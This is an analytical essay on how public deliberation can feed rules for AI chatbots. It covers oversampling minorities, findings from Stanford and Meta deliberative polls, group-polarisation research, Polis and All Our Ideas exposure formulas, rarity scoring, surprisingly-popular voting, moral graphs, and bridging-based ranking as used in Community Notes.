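Organisers who know which group they might miss can recruit a larger share of the panel from it than its share of the population, then give each of its members' answers less weight. For example, in a panel of 300 drawn from the population in the 1,000-person example, where screen-reader users (group C) make up 10 per cent, a random draw would include about 30 of them. The organisers could instead recruit 120 and fill the other 180 places from groups A and B. They would then multiply each answer from C by 30/120 = 0.25 and every other answer by 270/180 = 1.5. C would make up 40 per cent of the people deliberating but still only 10 per cent of the weighted count.

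The organisers also learn much more about C. On a question that splits its members evenly, the margin of error falls from about 18 percentage points to 9. But estimates for everyone together become slightly less precise, because the weights are unequal. The usual formula for the effective sample size divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. Here it gives 90,000/412.5, so the panel of 300 is about as precise as a simple random sample of 218. Participants who see four screen-reader users in a group of ten may also overestimate how common such users are, so the organisers should tell participants the real figure.

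The 2023 forum suggests why this can be worthwhile. Chang and colleagues write that Spaniards with no more than primary education gave one proposal 30 to 40 percentage points less support than other Spaniards. But this group made up 0.98 per cent of 414 participants, or about four people. The equivalent American group had about eleven, so a gap of 20 points there reflects the answers of roughly two people. No later weighting can make such small groups a reliable guide to everyone with little schooling.

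Oversampling works for groups that a recruiter can identify by asking, such as blind people, speakers of a minority language or residents of a remote region. It does much less for novel views, because a recruiter can't tell in advance who will think of something new.

#### Separate sessions

Another way to hear from a small group is to meet with it separately. Researchers led by Stevie Bergman at Google DeepMind did this for *STELA* (2024). They held deliberative discussions about language model outputs with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, including African American and Southeast Asian participants. The researchers concluded that such discussions can bring out norms that people hold but have never had to put into words.

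In a separate session, C's members wouldn't have to spend time explaining what a screen reader is. They could compare problems, find out where they disagree and work out what they want from a chatbot. But nobody in A or B would hear them, and nobody would test their proposals against other people's needs. A sensible order is a separate session first and mixed groups afterwards, with C's own account of the problem in everyone's briefing. A few dozen people can't speak for a whole community, so a separate session is better for identifying issues than for measuring how many people care about them.

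### What the AI polls found

Since 2023, the Stanford lab has run at least five of these events on AI:

| Topic | Date | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots (Meta) | October 2023 | 1,545 in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States |
| AI agents (Meta) | October 2024 | 887 in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey |
| AI policy | October 2025 | 202 across the United States and 52 in Colorado |
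| AI agents (industry-wide) | November 2025 | 503 in India and the United States |
| AI glasses (Meta) | November 2025 | 319 in the United States |

In 2023, participants wanted disclosure and control above all. After deliberating, 78 per cent of American participants favoured letting chatbots use past conversations if users know about it and can see and delete their history, up from 67 per cent. Support for doing this without telling users fell to 34 per cent. Most participants in every country wanted chatbots to offer friendly companionship but not romance. Participants in the 2024 forum considered nineteen proposals about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user. They preferred actively choosing what an agent remembers to relying on a default setting, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*.

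The industry-wide forum brought Meta together with Cohere, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They became more open to these uses if an agent had to get approval before completing an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries preferred agents that adapt to their culture, if the agent asks about it rather than guessing from their location or language. The lab announced a broader forum for 2026 with more companies, but it does not appear to have published any results by early December.

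The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* covers a different kind of system. Participants discussed proposals from the Colorado Consumer AI Act, which concerns algorithms that make predictions and decisions in areas such as work, healthcare and housing. The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado. Colorado had 52 participants, so a 10 per cent minority there would be about five people.

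Participants learned only a modest amount at these events. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) found that at the forum on AI glasses, the share who could define a hallucination (a false statement that a language model presents as fact) rose from 38 to 55 per cent. Afterwards, only 13 per cent could say what data such models use, hardly more than before. In all ten national samples from Meta's forums between 2023 and 2025, the share of participants who thought AI had a positive effect on their lives also rose. Meta co-organised these events, so slanted briefing material is one possible explanation.

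### What averages hide

Chang and colleagues give the shares of participants who opposed, favoured or had no view on most proposals, before and after deliberation. They also compare men with women, young with old, and people who had used chatbots with people who hadn't. Neither their study nor the lab's report on AI glasses shows whether people who started out in the minority on a question changed their views.

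For example, one proposal from the glasses forum would let the glasses process the wearer's surroundings all the time and automatically determine when to record.

| Always-on recording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 18.2% | 16.0% |
| In the middle | 13.8% | 7.4% |
| Oppose | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Don't know or no answer | 13.3% | 3.9% |

The number of supporters fell from about 58 to about 51, but the table doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Perhaps seven supporters gave up the idea and the rest of the minority kept it under pressure. Or perhaps all 58 gave it up, and 51 others adopted it after hearing a good argument. Each participant answers both surveys, so the lab could show which happened by publishing how many people moved from each answer to each other answer.

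Participants in that forum also raised a point that the survey could not record. They worried about bystanders' privacy but supported autonomous processing for people with disabilities, since it could help a blind or deaf person interpret their surroundings without repeatedly granting permission. None of the three proposals on recording made an exception for accessibility, so someone who opposed always-on glasses in general but wanted them for blind users could only give a rating on the general question.

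Minority positions sometimes grow during deliberation. In Germany, support for letting informed users have any relationship they like with a chatbot, including a romantic one, rose from 26 to 37 per cent in 2023. Opposition stayed at about 50 per cent, so the net gain came from people who had been undecided or in the middle. The German participants' average on this question started well below their control group's (3.77 against 4.83), so some of the rise may be a return towards normal. Other minorities shrank. In Spain, the share of participants who wanted chatbots to disclose that they are bots in every response fell from about 22 to 6 per cent, as many came to prefer occasional reminders.

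Discussion left most average answers roughly where they were. Chang and colleagues compared participants with controls on 36 questions in each of four countries. The two groups' changes differed significantly in 30 of the 144 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about seven. In the United States, they differed significantly on four of the 36 questions. These results give little support to critics who expect participants to go along with the group, or to people who expect a good discussion to transform public opinion.

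### Whether small groups silence dissent

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against relying on group discussion. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (2002), he argued that a group which leans one way before talking usually leans further that way afterwards, because its members hear more arguments for the side they already favour and want the others to think well of them. He later tested this in Colorado with David Schkade and Reid Hastie, in a study published as *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007). Residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs talked in small groups with people from their own city. After discussing subjects such as climate change, people held more extreme opinions and differed less from the rest of their group, even when they answered privately.

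The Colorado groups were like-minded by design. A deliberative poll mixes people, gives them arguments from both sides and never asks a group for a joint verdict. Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for three kinds of distortion in 21 deliberative polls, using 2,601 combinations of a small group and an issue:

- Homogenisation: opinions within a group become more alike.
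- Polarisation: the group's average moves further towards the end of the scale it already leaned to.
- Domination: the group moves towards the opinions of its socially advantaged members.

They found none of these to be strong or routine. Opinions became very slightly more alike, and groups were, if anything, a little more likely to move towards the middle and away from the advantaged members' position. Fishkin has an obvious interest in this result, but it rests on far more groups than the Colorado experiment and on the procedure that AI companies use. The result is still an average, and people with unusual views could have a miserable time in one group in ten without changing that average much.

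Meta's forums also had mixed results. In 2023, the views of people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. But Brazilian men and women moved apart on whether chatbots should be humanlike, as men's support rose from 60 to 63 per cent and women's fell from 53 to 49. In Spain, the gap between men and women over romantic chatbots shrank from 19 points to 12 because women moved towards the men's position. The men may have dominated the discussion or had better arguments, and the figures don't show which. At the glasses forum, over 90 per cent of participants agreed that the platform gave everyone an opportunity to take part, though 20 per cent thought it sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions.

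Sunstein thought that discussion among like-minded people could help those whose views would otherwise go unheard, as long as they did not stay isolated. This supports giving C a separate session first and then placing its members in mixed groups. Without the mixed groups, they might talk one another into demands that they would drop after hearing how those demands would burden others.

#### One dissenter or two

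How organisers distribute a minority across groups may matter as much as how many members they recruit. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people had to match the lengths of lines after hearing everybody else in the room give the same wrong answer. They went along with the wrong answer about a third of the time. When one other person answered correctly, they went along with it only about a quarter as often.

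If the 30 members of C in a random panel of 300 are spread across all 30 groups, everybody meets a screen-reader user, but each user argues alone. Placing them in pairs gives each one an ally, but half the panel never hears from them. Oversampling avoids this tradeoff, because 120 members of C would be enough for four in every group. The pressure to conform is probably weaker in a moderated discussion than in Asch's experiments, because his participants faced a question with an obvious answer and nobody gave reasons.

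#### Does dissent improve the decision?

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argued in 1986 that people who face a majority tend to concentrate on its position, while people who face a persistent minority consider more possibilities, including some that neither side has proposed. On this account, a dissenter can be useful even when wrong. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, found that a person who held the minority view stimulated more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. Listing counterarguments in the briefing is therefore probably less useful than including a participant who believes them.

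Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether dissent leads to better choices. They had 135 groups of three people pick the best of four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could identify the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that began in agreement on a wrong candidate almost never found the right one. Groups that began divided did better, mainly because they discussed the candidates more intensively. They did better even when no member had initially favoured the right candidate, and better still when one had.

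These experiments support hearing rare views when participants hold different pieces of relevant information. A rule about answer formats fits that condition, because C's members know things about screen readers that the others don't. The experiments provide much less evidence about clashes of values, where nobody has an unshared fact that would settle the disagreement. They also don't support giving the dissenter extra votes, because the benefit came from what the rest of the group did after hearing the disagreement.

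Preparation may also help people to listen. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some thought through their position with a chatbot that asked questions without steering them, some reflected unaided, and some did not reflect. On a standard index of how well people justify their claims and respect opposing ones, groups that had used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups that had not reflected, so a randomly chosen chatbot group would outscore a randomly chosen no-reflection group about 59 per cent of the time. The effect was largest in groups that disagreed, and participants reported more empathy towards dissenters. However, better conversation doesn't guarantee that a minority's proposal gains support.

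### How far a hearing could carry S4

In the 1,000-person example, the plain-text rule S4 has 415 approvals, and S5, the rule on images and rich layout, has 815. The largest rise in support for a proposal at the glasses forum was 17.7 percentage points, for letting workplaces and schools set their own rules. The largest fall in 2023 was 15.2 points, in Spanish support for constant disclosure. If discussion raised support for S4 and lowered support for S5 by those amounts, S5 would still win by 663 approvals to 592.

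A first-hand account from someone who can't read the chatbot's answers might shift people's views more than a general debate about privacy does. But it would be more promising for someone in the discussion to propose offering both formats. That idea would count only if the organisers let groups write new proposals and added them to the second survey, and if enough other participants saw them.

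## Making rare and new statements visible

Novelty weighting favours rare, new or surprising statements, and is one way to put a new proposal in front of other participants. The term covers procedures that change what participants see, procedures that change a statement's score in the final count, and one that pays people for being right when most others are wrong.

### Showing new statements more often

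Polis, the platform in Anthropic's 2023 experiment, shows people one statement at a time. The software picks each one at random, but some statements have a better chance than others. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, give the formula for a statement's priority, which determines that chance:

Priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

- N is the number of votes on the statement so far.
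- A is the estimated share of people who agree with it, (agreements + 1) / (N + 2).
- P is the estimated share who pass, worked out in the same way.
- E, for "extremity", is larger the more a vote on the statement helps to place people on Polis's map of opinions.

The last factor is the bonus for newness. It equals 9 when nobody has voted, 1.5 after 20 votes and almost exactly 1 after 50. The following values set E to zero for every statement, to keep the arithmetic simple:

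| Statement | Votes | Agree | Pass | Calculation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brand new | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0.50 × 0.50 × 9)² | 5.06 |
| Popular | 20 | 17 | 2 | (0.82 × 0.86 × 1.5)² | 1.12 |
| About as popular as S4, the plain-text rule | 20 | 8 | 2 | (0.41 × 0.86 × 1.5)² | 0.28 |
| Rare view | 20 | 1 | 2 | (0.09 × 0.86 × 1.5)² | 0.014 |

The brand-new statement is 4.5 times as likely to appear next as the popular one, but after 20 votes, the popular statement is 81 times as likely to appear as the rare one. So Polis favours new statements at first but does little for views that stay rare. If 1 per cent of participants hold a view, there is an 82 per cent chance that none of the first 20 voters share it.

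A high E can make up some of the difference. But according to *Semi Randomly*, a page from The Computational Democracy Project (the non-profit behind Polis), the statements that benefit are divisive ones. A statement that nearly everyone rejects is not divisive, so it would not benefit.

Statements can also lose priority when voters pass on them. The Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing* treats frequent passes as a sign that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but notes that people may also pass on expert opinions because of the technical language. If ten of the first 20 voters pass on a statement about how screen readers handle tables, its priority is about two-thirds lower than if two had passed, even with the same number of agreements. Small and colleagues also concede that early statements end up with more votes than late ones despite the bonus.

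All Our Ideas, a website that shows people two ideas and asks which is better, has a simpler rule. Salganik and Levy (2012) explain in *Wiki surveys* that it gives each pair a weight of 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of votes on that pair so far, with a cap so that no pair appears too often. A pair with no votes is therefore ten times as likely to appear as one with nine. Unlike in Polis, an idea's popularity doesn't affect how often people see it. This suits rare views better, but participants spend as much time on bad ideas as on good ones.

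Organisers can undo either rule by adding other criteria. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* warns that software that ranks comments by civility disproportionately marks down comments in African American English and comments about encounters with racism.

Polis at least publishes its formula, which People Powered's *Transparency and explainability* cites as a good example. Publication lets outsiders do calculations like those above, but it doesn't guarantee that the software follows the formula. A 2025 update to the code fixed a bug that had set every statement's priority to zero. Discussing that update, Polis's founder Colin Megill suggested that very large conversations might need a different mix: about 30 per cent of statements on topics picked for each user, 30 per cent on topics important to everyone, and 30 per cent from the existing formula. With that mix,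 a statement about screen readers might reach more people who already care about the subject and fewer who have never thought about it.

### What participants add to a list

Letting participants write statements matters because organisers don't think of everything. Salganik and Levy cite an experiment in which researchers asked what people value in a job. When the question listed five options, virtually everyone picked one of them, but when it listed none, nearly 60 per cent gave an answer that wasn't among the five.

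Their evidence comes from two surveys on All Our Ideas. In 2010 the New York City Mayor's Office asked how to make the city greener and started the list with 25 ideas. Residents sent in 464 more, and staff accepted 244 after removing duplicates and inappropriate entries. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started a similar survey on education with 60 ideas, later withdrew six of them, and accepted 231 from participants. Each idea's score was the estimated chance that a randomly chosen respondent would prefer it to another randomly chosen idea. Participants had written eight of the ten best-scoring ideas in New York and seven of the ten in the OECD survey, as well as some of the worst-scoring ideas.

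Those totals make participants' ideas look better than they were on average. On the New York list, two of the 25 official ideas made the top ten (8 per cent), against eight of the 244 from participants (3 per cent). The OECD figures show the same pattern, with 6 per cent against 3. As Salganik and Levy explain, participants' ideas were worse on average but more numerous and more varied, and a large, varied set usually contains a few excellent ones. This is a good argument for accepting many statements, provided that a vote then removes the bad ones.

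Some of the winning ideas were new to the officials. One resident suggested plugging ships into the electricity grid so that they wouldn't idle their engines in port, which involved both freight and energy, areas the office handled separately. Other winners stated an old idea more specifically. The top idea in New York was to ban fracking, a method of drilling for oil and gas, in the watershed that supplies the city's drinking water. Staff said they would have written something more general about protecting the watershed.

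All these ideas did well once people saw them, though, and the respondents were volunteers, not a random sample. The surveys are evidence that exposure helps new and potentially popular ideas, but not that it helps a minority whose view most people still reject after reading it.

### Scoring rarity

Psychologists who study creativity have long scored ideas, such as unusual uses for a brick, by how few people think of them. *MUSERAG* (Bangash, Veera and colleagues, 2025) compares the usual formulas. If m of N people voice an idea, one formula scores it 1 − m/N and another 1/m. Among 1,000 people, an idea that ten voice scores 0.99 on the first formula and 0.1 on the second, while an idea that 300 voice scores 0.70 and 0.003. Cruder versions give a point only to ideas that a single person voiced, or give three points to ideas voiced by up to 1 per cent of people, two points for up to 3 per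 cent and one for up to 10 per cent.

These scores measure how unusual an idea is. As weights in a vote, they produce strange results. In the 1,000-person example, suppose that each approval counts for 1 − m/N, where m is now the number of people who approve of the statement:

| Statement | Approvals | Weight of each | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: say when unsure | 850 | 0.150 | 127.5 |
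| S2: a rule that A favours | 660 | 0.340 | 224.4 |
| S3: a rule that B favours | 460 | 0.540 | 248.4 |
| S4: plain-text version | 415 | 0.585 | 242.8 |
| S5: images and rich layout | 815 | 0.185 | 150.8 |

S4 now gets one of the two places, as its supporters wanted. But the other place goes to S3, which only group B likes, and S1 comes last even though at least 70 per cent of every group approves of it. The weighted total is highest for a statement that exactly half the participants support, and a rule that all 1,000 participants approved would score zero. The other formula, which counts each approval as 1/m, is no better, because every statement with any support totals exactly 1 and they all tie.

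A rarity score also depends on which statements the organisers treat as the same. Bangash and colleagues had two trained assistants group the ideas that 109 people produced in five tasks. One assistant made about 400 groups per task and the other about 231. People's overall originality rankings were still fairly similar under the two groupings, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.79, but the score of a single statement can depend heavily on the grouping. Suppose all 100 members of group C write in about screen readers. If an assistant groups their statements as one idea, it scores 1/100 = 0.01. If the assistant splits them into "plain text", "no tables" and "describe every image", with about 33 people behind each, each idea scores about 0.03. Participants can also raise their scores by rewording a common idea, and an organised group could do that hundreds of times.

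### Careless answers

People who answer without reading inflate support for rare views proportionally more than for common ones. Suppose that ten of the 1,000 participants really hold a view, and 40 others tick boxes at random. If a quarter of those 40 tick the rare view, it gains ten false supporters, so half of its 20 apparent supporters are not real. If 300 people really held the view, the same ten false supporters would make up only about 3 per cent (10/310) of its total.

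| | Real supporters | Careless supporters | Share not real |
|---|---|---|---|
| View nobody holds | 0 | 10 | 100% |
| Rare view | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Common view | 300 | 10 | 3% |

Rarity scoring makes this worse. The view that nobody holds has ten apparent supporters, so it scores 1/10 = 0.1, twice as much as the real rare view, which has 20 and scores 0.05. Extra votes would also multiply the mistake. At a weight of six, which group C needed to get S4 onto the list, ten careless ticks would count as 60 votes.

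Organisers can reduce the problem by asking the same question again. If real supporters answer consistently and careless respondents tick at random each time, about 40 × ¼ × ¼ = 2.5 careless respondents will tick the rare view twice. The careless share of its apparent supporters then falls from a half to 2.5/12.5, or 20 per cent. Asking a third time would reduce it to about 6 per cent. Real inattention is probably less random than this, since someone who always ticks the top box will do it again unless the organisers change the order of the options.

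It also helps to ask supporters of a rare view to explain in a sentence why they hold it. Someone clicking through a survey can easily endorse a rule about screen readers by accident, but is unlikely to write a sensible reason for it by accident. One well-written explanation can therefore justify considering a view when ten unexplained ticks would not.

### Answers that are more popular than people expect

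Rarity scores don't measure whether a view is right. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed a way to find correct minority answers. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of what share of other people will give each answer. Their rule then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more people gave than people predicted on average.

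Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a large, famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) gives numbers for a case like this, in which 60 per cent of people answer yes and expect 90 per cent to agree, while 40 per cent answer no and expect 60 per cent to say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60 = 78 per cent. Only 60 per cent said yes, so "no", the correct answer, is more popular than people predicted. Choosing this "surprisingly popular" answer works here because the people who know about Harrisburg expect many others to get it wrong, while those who say yes expect almost everyone to agree with them.

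A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, scores individual participants. It takes the actual share of people who gave the participant's answer, divides it by the predicted share, and scores the answer as the logarithm of the result. It then adds points for accurate predictions. With the simple averages above, "no" scores ln(40/22) = 0.60 and "yes" scores ln(60/78) = −0.26. If participants reason as the theory assumes, they get the highest expected score by answering honestly.

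Prelec and colleagues tested the surprisingly popular rule on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48 per cent on state capitals but only 14 per cent on general knowledge. The majority's failure to recognise what some individuals did was clearest for art. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Most of them knew that expensive works are rare, and voting gave this shared knowledge too much weight by counting it once for every voter.

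The rule works without anyone checking the answer, so Prelec and colleagues think it could apply to questions that no one can verify, such as what would have happened under a different policy. But it does require an answer that the evidence favours, and many questions of value may not have one. Suppose there is no such answer, and participants expect 90 per cent support for S1 and it gets 85, while they expect 30 per cent for S4 and it gets 41.5. The rule would reject S1 and accept S4 only because people overestimated support for S1 and underestimated it for S4.

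The method can also go wrong on factual questions. Imagine that 5 per cent of participants believe vaccines cause autism and expect 10 per cent to agree with them, while everyone else expects 3 per cent. The average prediction is 3.35 per cent, which is below the actual 5 per cent, so the false belief is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the best-supported answer may be wrong when the available evidence is incomplete or misleading. In this example, the error arises because most people underestimate how common the belief is.

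The rule is also easy to manipulate. Suppose the average prediction for S4 is 45 per cent, so its actual support of 41.5 per cent falls short. If all 100 members of C claim to expect no support, the average prediction falls to 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 per cent and S4 wins, although nobody has changed their mind about it. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the original rule assumes people don't act strategically. Prelec and colleagues suggest the truth serum as a deterrent, since a false prediction loses points, but people who care a lot about a statement may accept losing a few points to make it win.

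The predictions are better used to find statements that deserve another look. If S4 has much more support than participants predicted, organisers can tell them so and bring it back for discussion. Some people may have kept quiet because they thought almost no one agreed with them.

### Paying people to be right when most are wrong

The procedures so far look for minority views that already exist. Mann and Helbing (2016), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, ask how to encourage people to go and find something that others have missed. They compare three ways to pay for a correct prediction when a share z of people get it right:

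| Scheme | Payment for being right | If 20% are right | If 80% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Market reward | 1/z | 5 | 1.25 |
| Minority reward | 1 if z is below one half, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |

They tested the schemes in a simulation where an outcome depended on up to 10,000 separate factors. Each simulated person watched one factor, voted according to it, and copied others who earned more. With 10,000 factors, the group was right about 80 per cent of the time when people spread themselves evenly across the factors. Under market rewards it was right only about 65 per cent of the time, because people ignored nine factors in ten. Under minority rewards it was right nearly every time.

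Mann and Helbing did not test their scheme on real people, and it works only if someone can later find out who was right. They exclude questions of taste and voters' preferences for this reason. In a vote on values, no later event reveals the right answer, so paying for minority opinions would reward people only for disagreeing.

Even when the truth comes out, favouring unusual opinions helps only sometimes. In *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?*, de Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues (2020) modelled people who prefer to listen to original thinkers. This preference kept group members from blindly copying one another when independent thinkers were right often enough and cared moderately about popularity, but the benefit disappeared on intrinsically difficult questions.

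Rewarding minority views could still help establish the facts behind a rule. Organisers might ask participants to predict what share of blind users will complete a task when the model uses tables and pictures, then run a trial. Someone who correctly predicted a low figure when most predicted a high one has shown that they know something useful, and the other participants should hear from them before the vote.

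### Asking which value is wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) designed a method for values that doesn't need a set of known correct answers. They object that picking popular values, or values with broad appeal, means "choosing the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". They instead propose a moral graph, a network of values in which arrows point from less wise values to wiser ones.

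Participants begin by choosing a difficult request to a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A language model, GPT-4, interviews each participant about what the chatbot should pay attention to and turns the answer into a short "values card". GPT-4 also writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and asks other participants whether the person in the story became wiser. "Wiser" here means that the new value either clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with something else that matters, so the person no longer needs the old one in that situation. If a majority says yes, an arrow from the old value to the new one is added to a graph of the values.

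For example, someone might start by valuing attractive answers, then come to value first checking that the reader can use them. Most members of A and B may never have thought of this second value, but they could recognise it as an improvement when they read the story.

Klingefjord and colleagues rank the values with PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. A value scores highly if arrows reach it from other high-scoring values. Suppose three values each have an arrow to a popular fourth value, which has one arrow to a rare value. By number of arrows, the popular value ranks first, with three to the rare value's one. With PageRank's usual settings, the rare value scores 0.38 and the popular one 0.34, because the popular value passes on much of its score. A rare view can therefore rank first with few original supporters, as long as most people who compare it with the leading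 value judge it wiser.

The trial involved 500 Americans and produced 85 values and 100 arrows. When participants saw where their own value had ended up, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. To test whether the ranking favoured relevant experience, Klingefjord and colleagues looked for participants who said they had had or considered an abortion. In the 60 conversations they found, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", which appeared in 22 per cent. As more participants' judgements came in, this value climbed towards the top of the PageRank list but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

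That is one value on one topic, so it is encouraging but weak evidence. The arrows also rest on few judgements. Each participant saw three stories, which makes 1,500 judgements, or at most 15 per arrow on average. The stories are a bigger concern, because GPT-4 was prompted to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people. A simple check would be to write a second story in which the same person moves in the opposite direction, and to keep the arrow only if readers reject that story.

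### Where to put the bonus

Most of these procedures can help a rare view either when organisers decide what people see or when they count the votes. Mistakes in counting are much more serious. If a vote takes ten seconds, showing a worthless statement to 50 people wastes about eight minutes of their combined time, and then they reject it. But if a novelty bonus puts the same statement into the model specification, it affects everyone who uses the model, and nobody has had a proper chance to reject it.

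A statement's rarity should therefore affect how widely it is shown but not how votes for it are counted, because rarity suggests that people haven't considered the statement, not that they would be wrong to reject it. Moral graphs fit this distinction better than rarity scores do, since a rare value can't rise until a majority has compared it with another value and preferred it. The surprisingly popular rule and minority rewards can help settle factual questions, but the vote on a proposed rule for AI behaviour should stay separate.

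A workable exposure rule would guarantee every statement a minimum number of votes before its popularity affects how often people see it. In Anthropic's experiment, a minimum of 50 votes for each of the 275 statements would have used 13,750 of the 38,252 votes, leaving nearly two-thirds for Polis to allocate freely. Fifty votes measure a statement's overall support only to within about 14 percentage points, and only about five of them would come from a group the size of C. Organisers should therefore use the minimum to decide what to discuss further, not to decide what to adopt. A statement that arrives too late to reach 50 votes should carry its votes into the next round.

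## Selecting statements that opposing groups both accept

After participants have voted on the statements, the organisers must decide which ones to keep. Bridging-based ranking favours statements that win support across groups that usually disagree. Anthropic used a version of it in its 2023 experiment, and the social network X uses another to decide which fact-checks its users see.

Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, describe the aim as increasing understanding and trust across divides without making everyone think alike. They consider "diverse approval" a promising signal, meaning that people approve of something from somebody they would normally disagree with. If a camp with 60 per cent of participants loves a statement and the opposing camp hates it, the statement has majority approval but not diverse approval. Diverse approval doesn't require the two camps to share an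 opinion, since people can find an opponent's statement fair or helpful and still disagree with it.

### Three ways to score a statement

The simplest way to score a statement is by its lowest approval rate in any group. If 90 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of another approve of a statement, it scores 0.40. In *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026) applied this score to Americans' opinions about protest. They grouped participants by how they described their own politics on a five-step scale from "very liberal" to "very conservative".

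Group-informed consensus, the Polis score that Anthropic used, multiplies the groups' approval rates together. The two scores can disagree about which of two statements is better:

| Approval in two groups | Lowest rate | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 100% and 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% and 70% | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The product also shrinks with every extra group. With Anthropic's cutoff, a statement equally popular in every group needed 85 per cent approval in each if there were two groups, and would have needed about 94 per cent if there were five. A developer that keeps the same cutoff while its software finds more groups therefore makes the test stricter, perhaps without noticing.

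#### The formula behind Community Notes

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, doesn't sort people into groups. Volunteers write short notes on posts that may be misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). From these ratings, the software works out a position for every rater and every note on a single line of opinion, using a technique called matrix factorization. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, several of whom work on Community Notes, give the formula for the rating that the software expects rater u to give note n:

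rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the average rating across the whole system.
- i_u is how generous this rater is compared with others.
- i_n is how helpful raters in general find this note, after allowing for the other terms.
- f_u is the rater's position on the line of opinion.
- f_n is the note's position on the same line.

The term f_u × f_n raises the expected rating when the rater and the note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The software looks for the values that best reproduce all the ratings. X shows a note to the public only if its i_n passes about 0.40.

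One-sided support hardly raises i_n because f_u × f_n already explains it. Suppose that the average rating is 0.5, all raters are equally generous, and each of them sits at either +1 or −1. Ignoring some small corrections, three notes would come out like this:

| Ratings from the +1 side | Ratings from the −1 side | i_n | f_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Helpful | 0.50 | 0 |
| Helpful | Not helpful | 0 | 0.50 |
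| Helpful | None yet | 0.08 | 0.42 |

Only one pair of values for i_n and f_n fits each of the first two notes. For the note that divides the raters, the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 on one side and 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 on the other. Any i_n and f_n that add up to 0.5 would fit the last note, so the software chooses between them by penalising large values. As Laprevotte explains in *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the penalty is 0.15 times the square of i_n but only 0.03 times the square of f_n, so the total is smallest when f_n is five times as large as i_n. Ten thousand ratings from the same side would leave i_n at about 0.08.

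X also requires f_n to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, which excludes notes that lean heavily to one side. Coordinated accounts can still fake agreement between opposing groups.

### The example, with and without group C

In the 1,000-person example, group A has 600 members, group B has 300, and group C consists of 100 screen-reader users. The table compares scores when the organisers recognise all three groups with scores when the software merges C into B. The merged group's approval of S5 is (270 + 5)/400, or 0.69, because B's supporters far outnumber C's opponents.

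| Statement | Lowest rate, three groups | Lowest rate, C merged into B | Product, three groups | Product, C merged into B | One line of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1: say when unsure | 0.70 | 0.775 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| S2: a rule that A favours | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| S3: a rule that B favours | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| S4: plain-text version | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
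| S5: images and rich layout | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| **Two winners** | S1, S4 | S1, S5 | S1, S4 | S1, S5 | S1, S5 |

With three groups, C gets the rule it wants and avoids the one that harms it. After the merger, the result is the same as under majority weighting, even though nobody has changed a vote. C's protection depends entirely on whether the organisers or their software classify it as a separate group.

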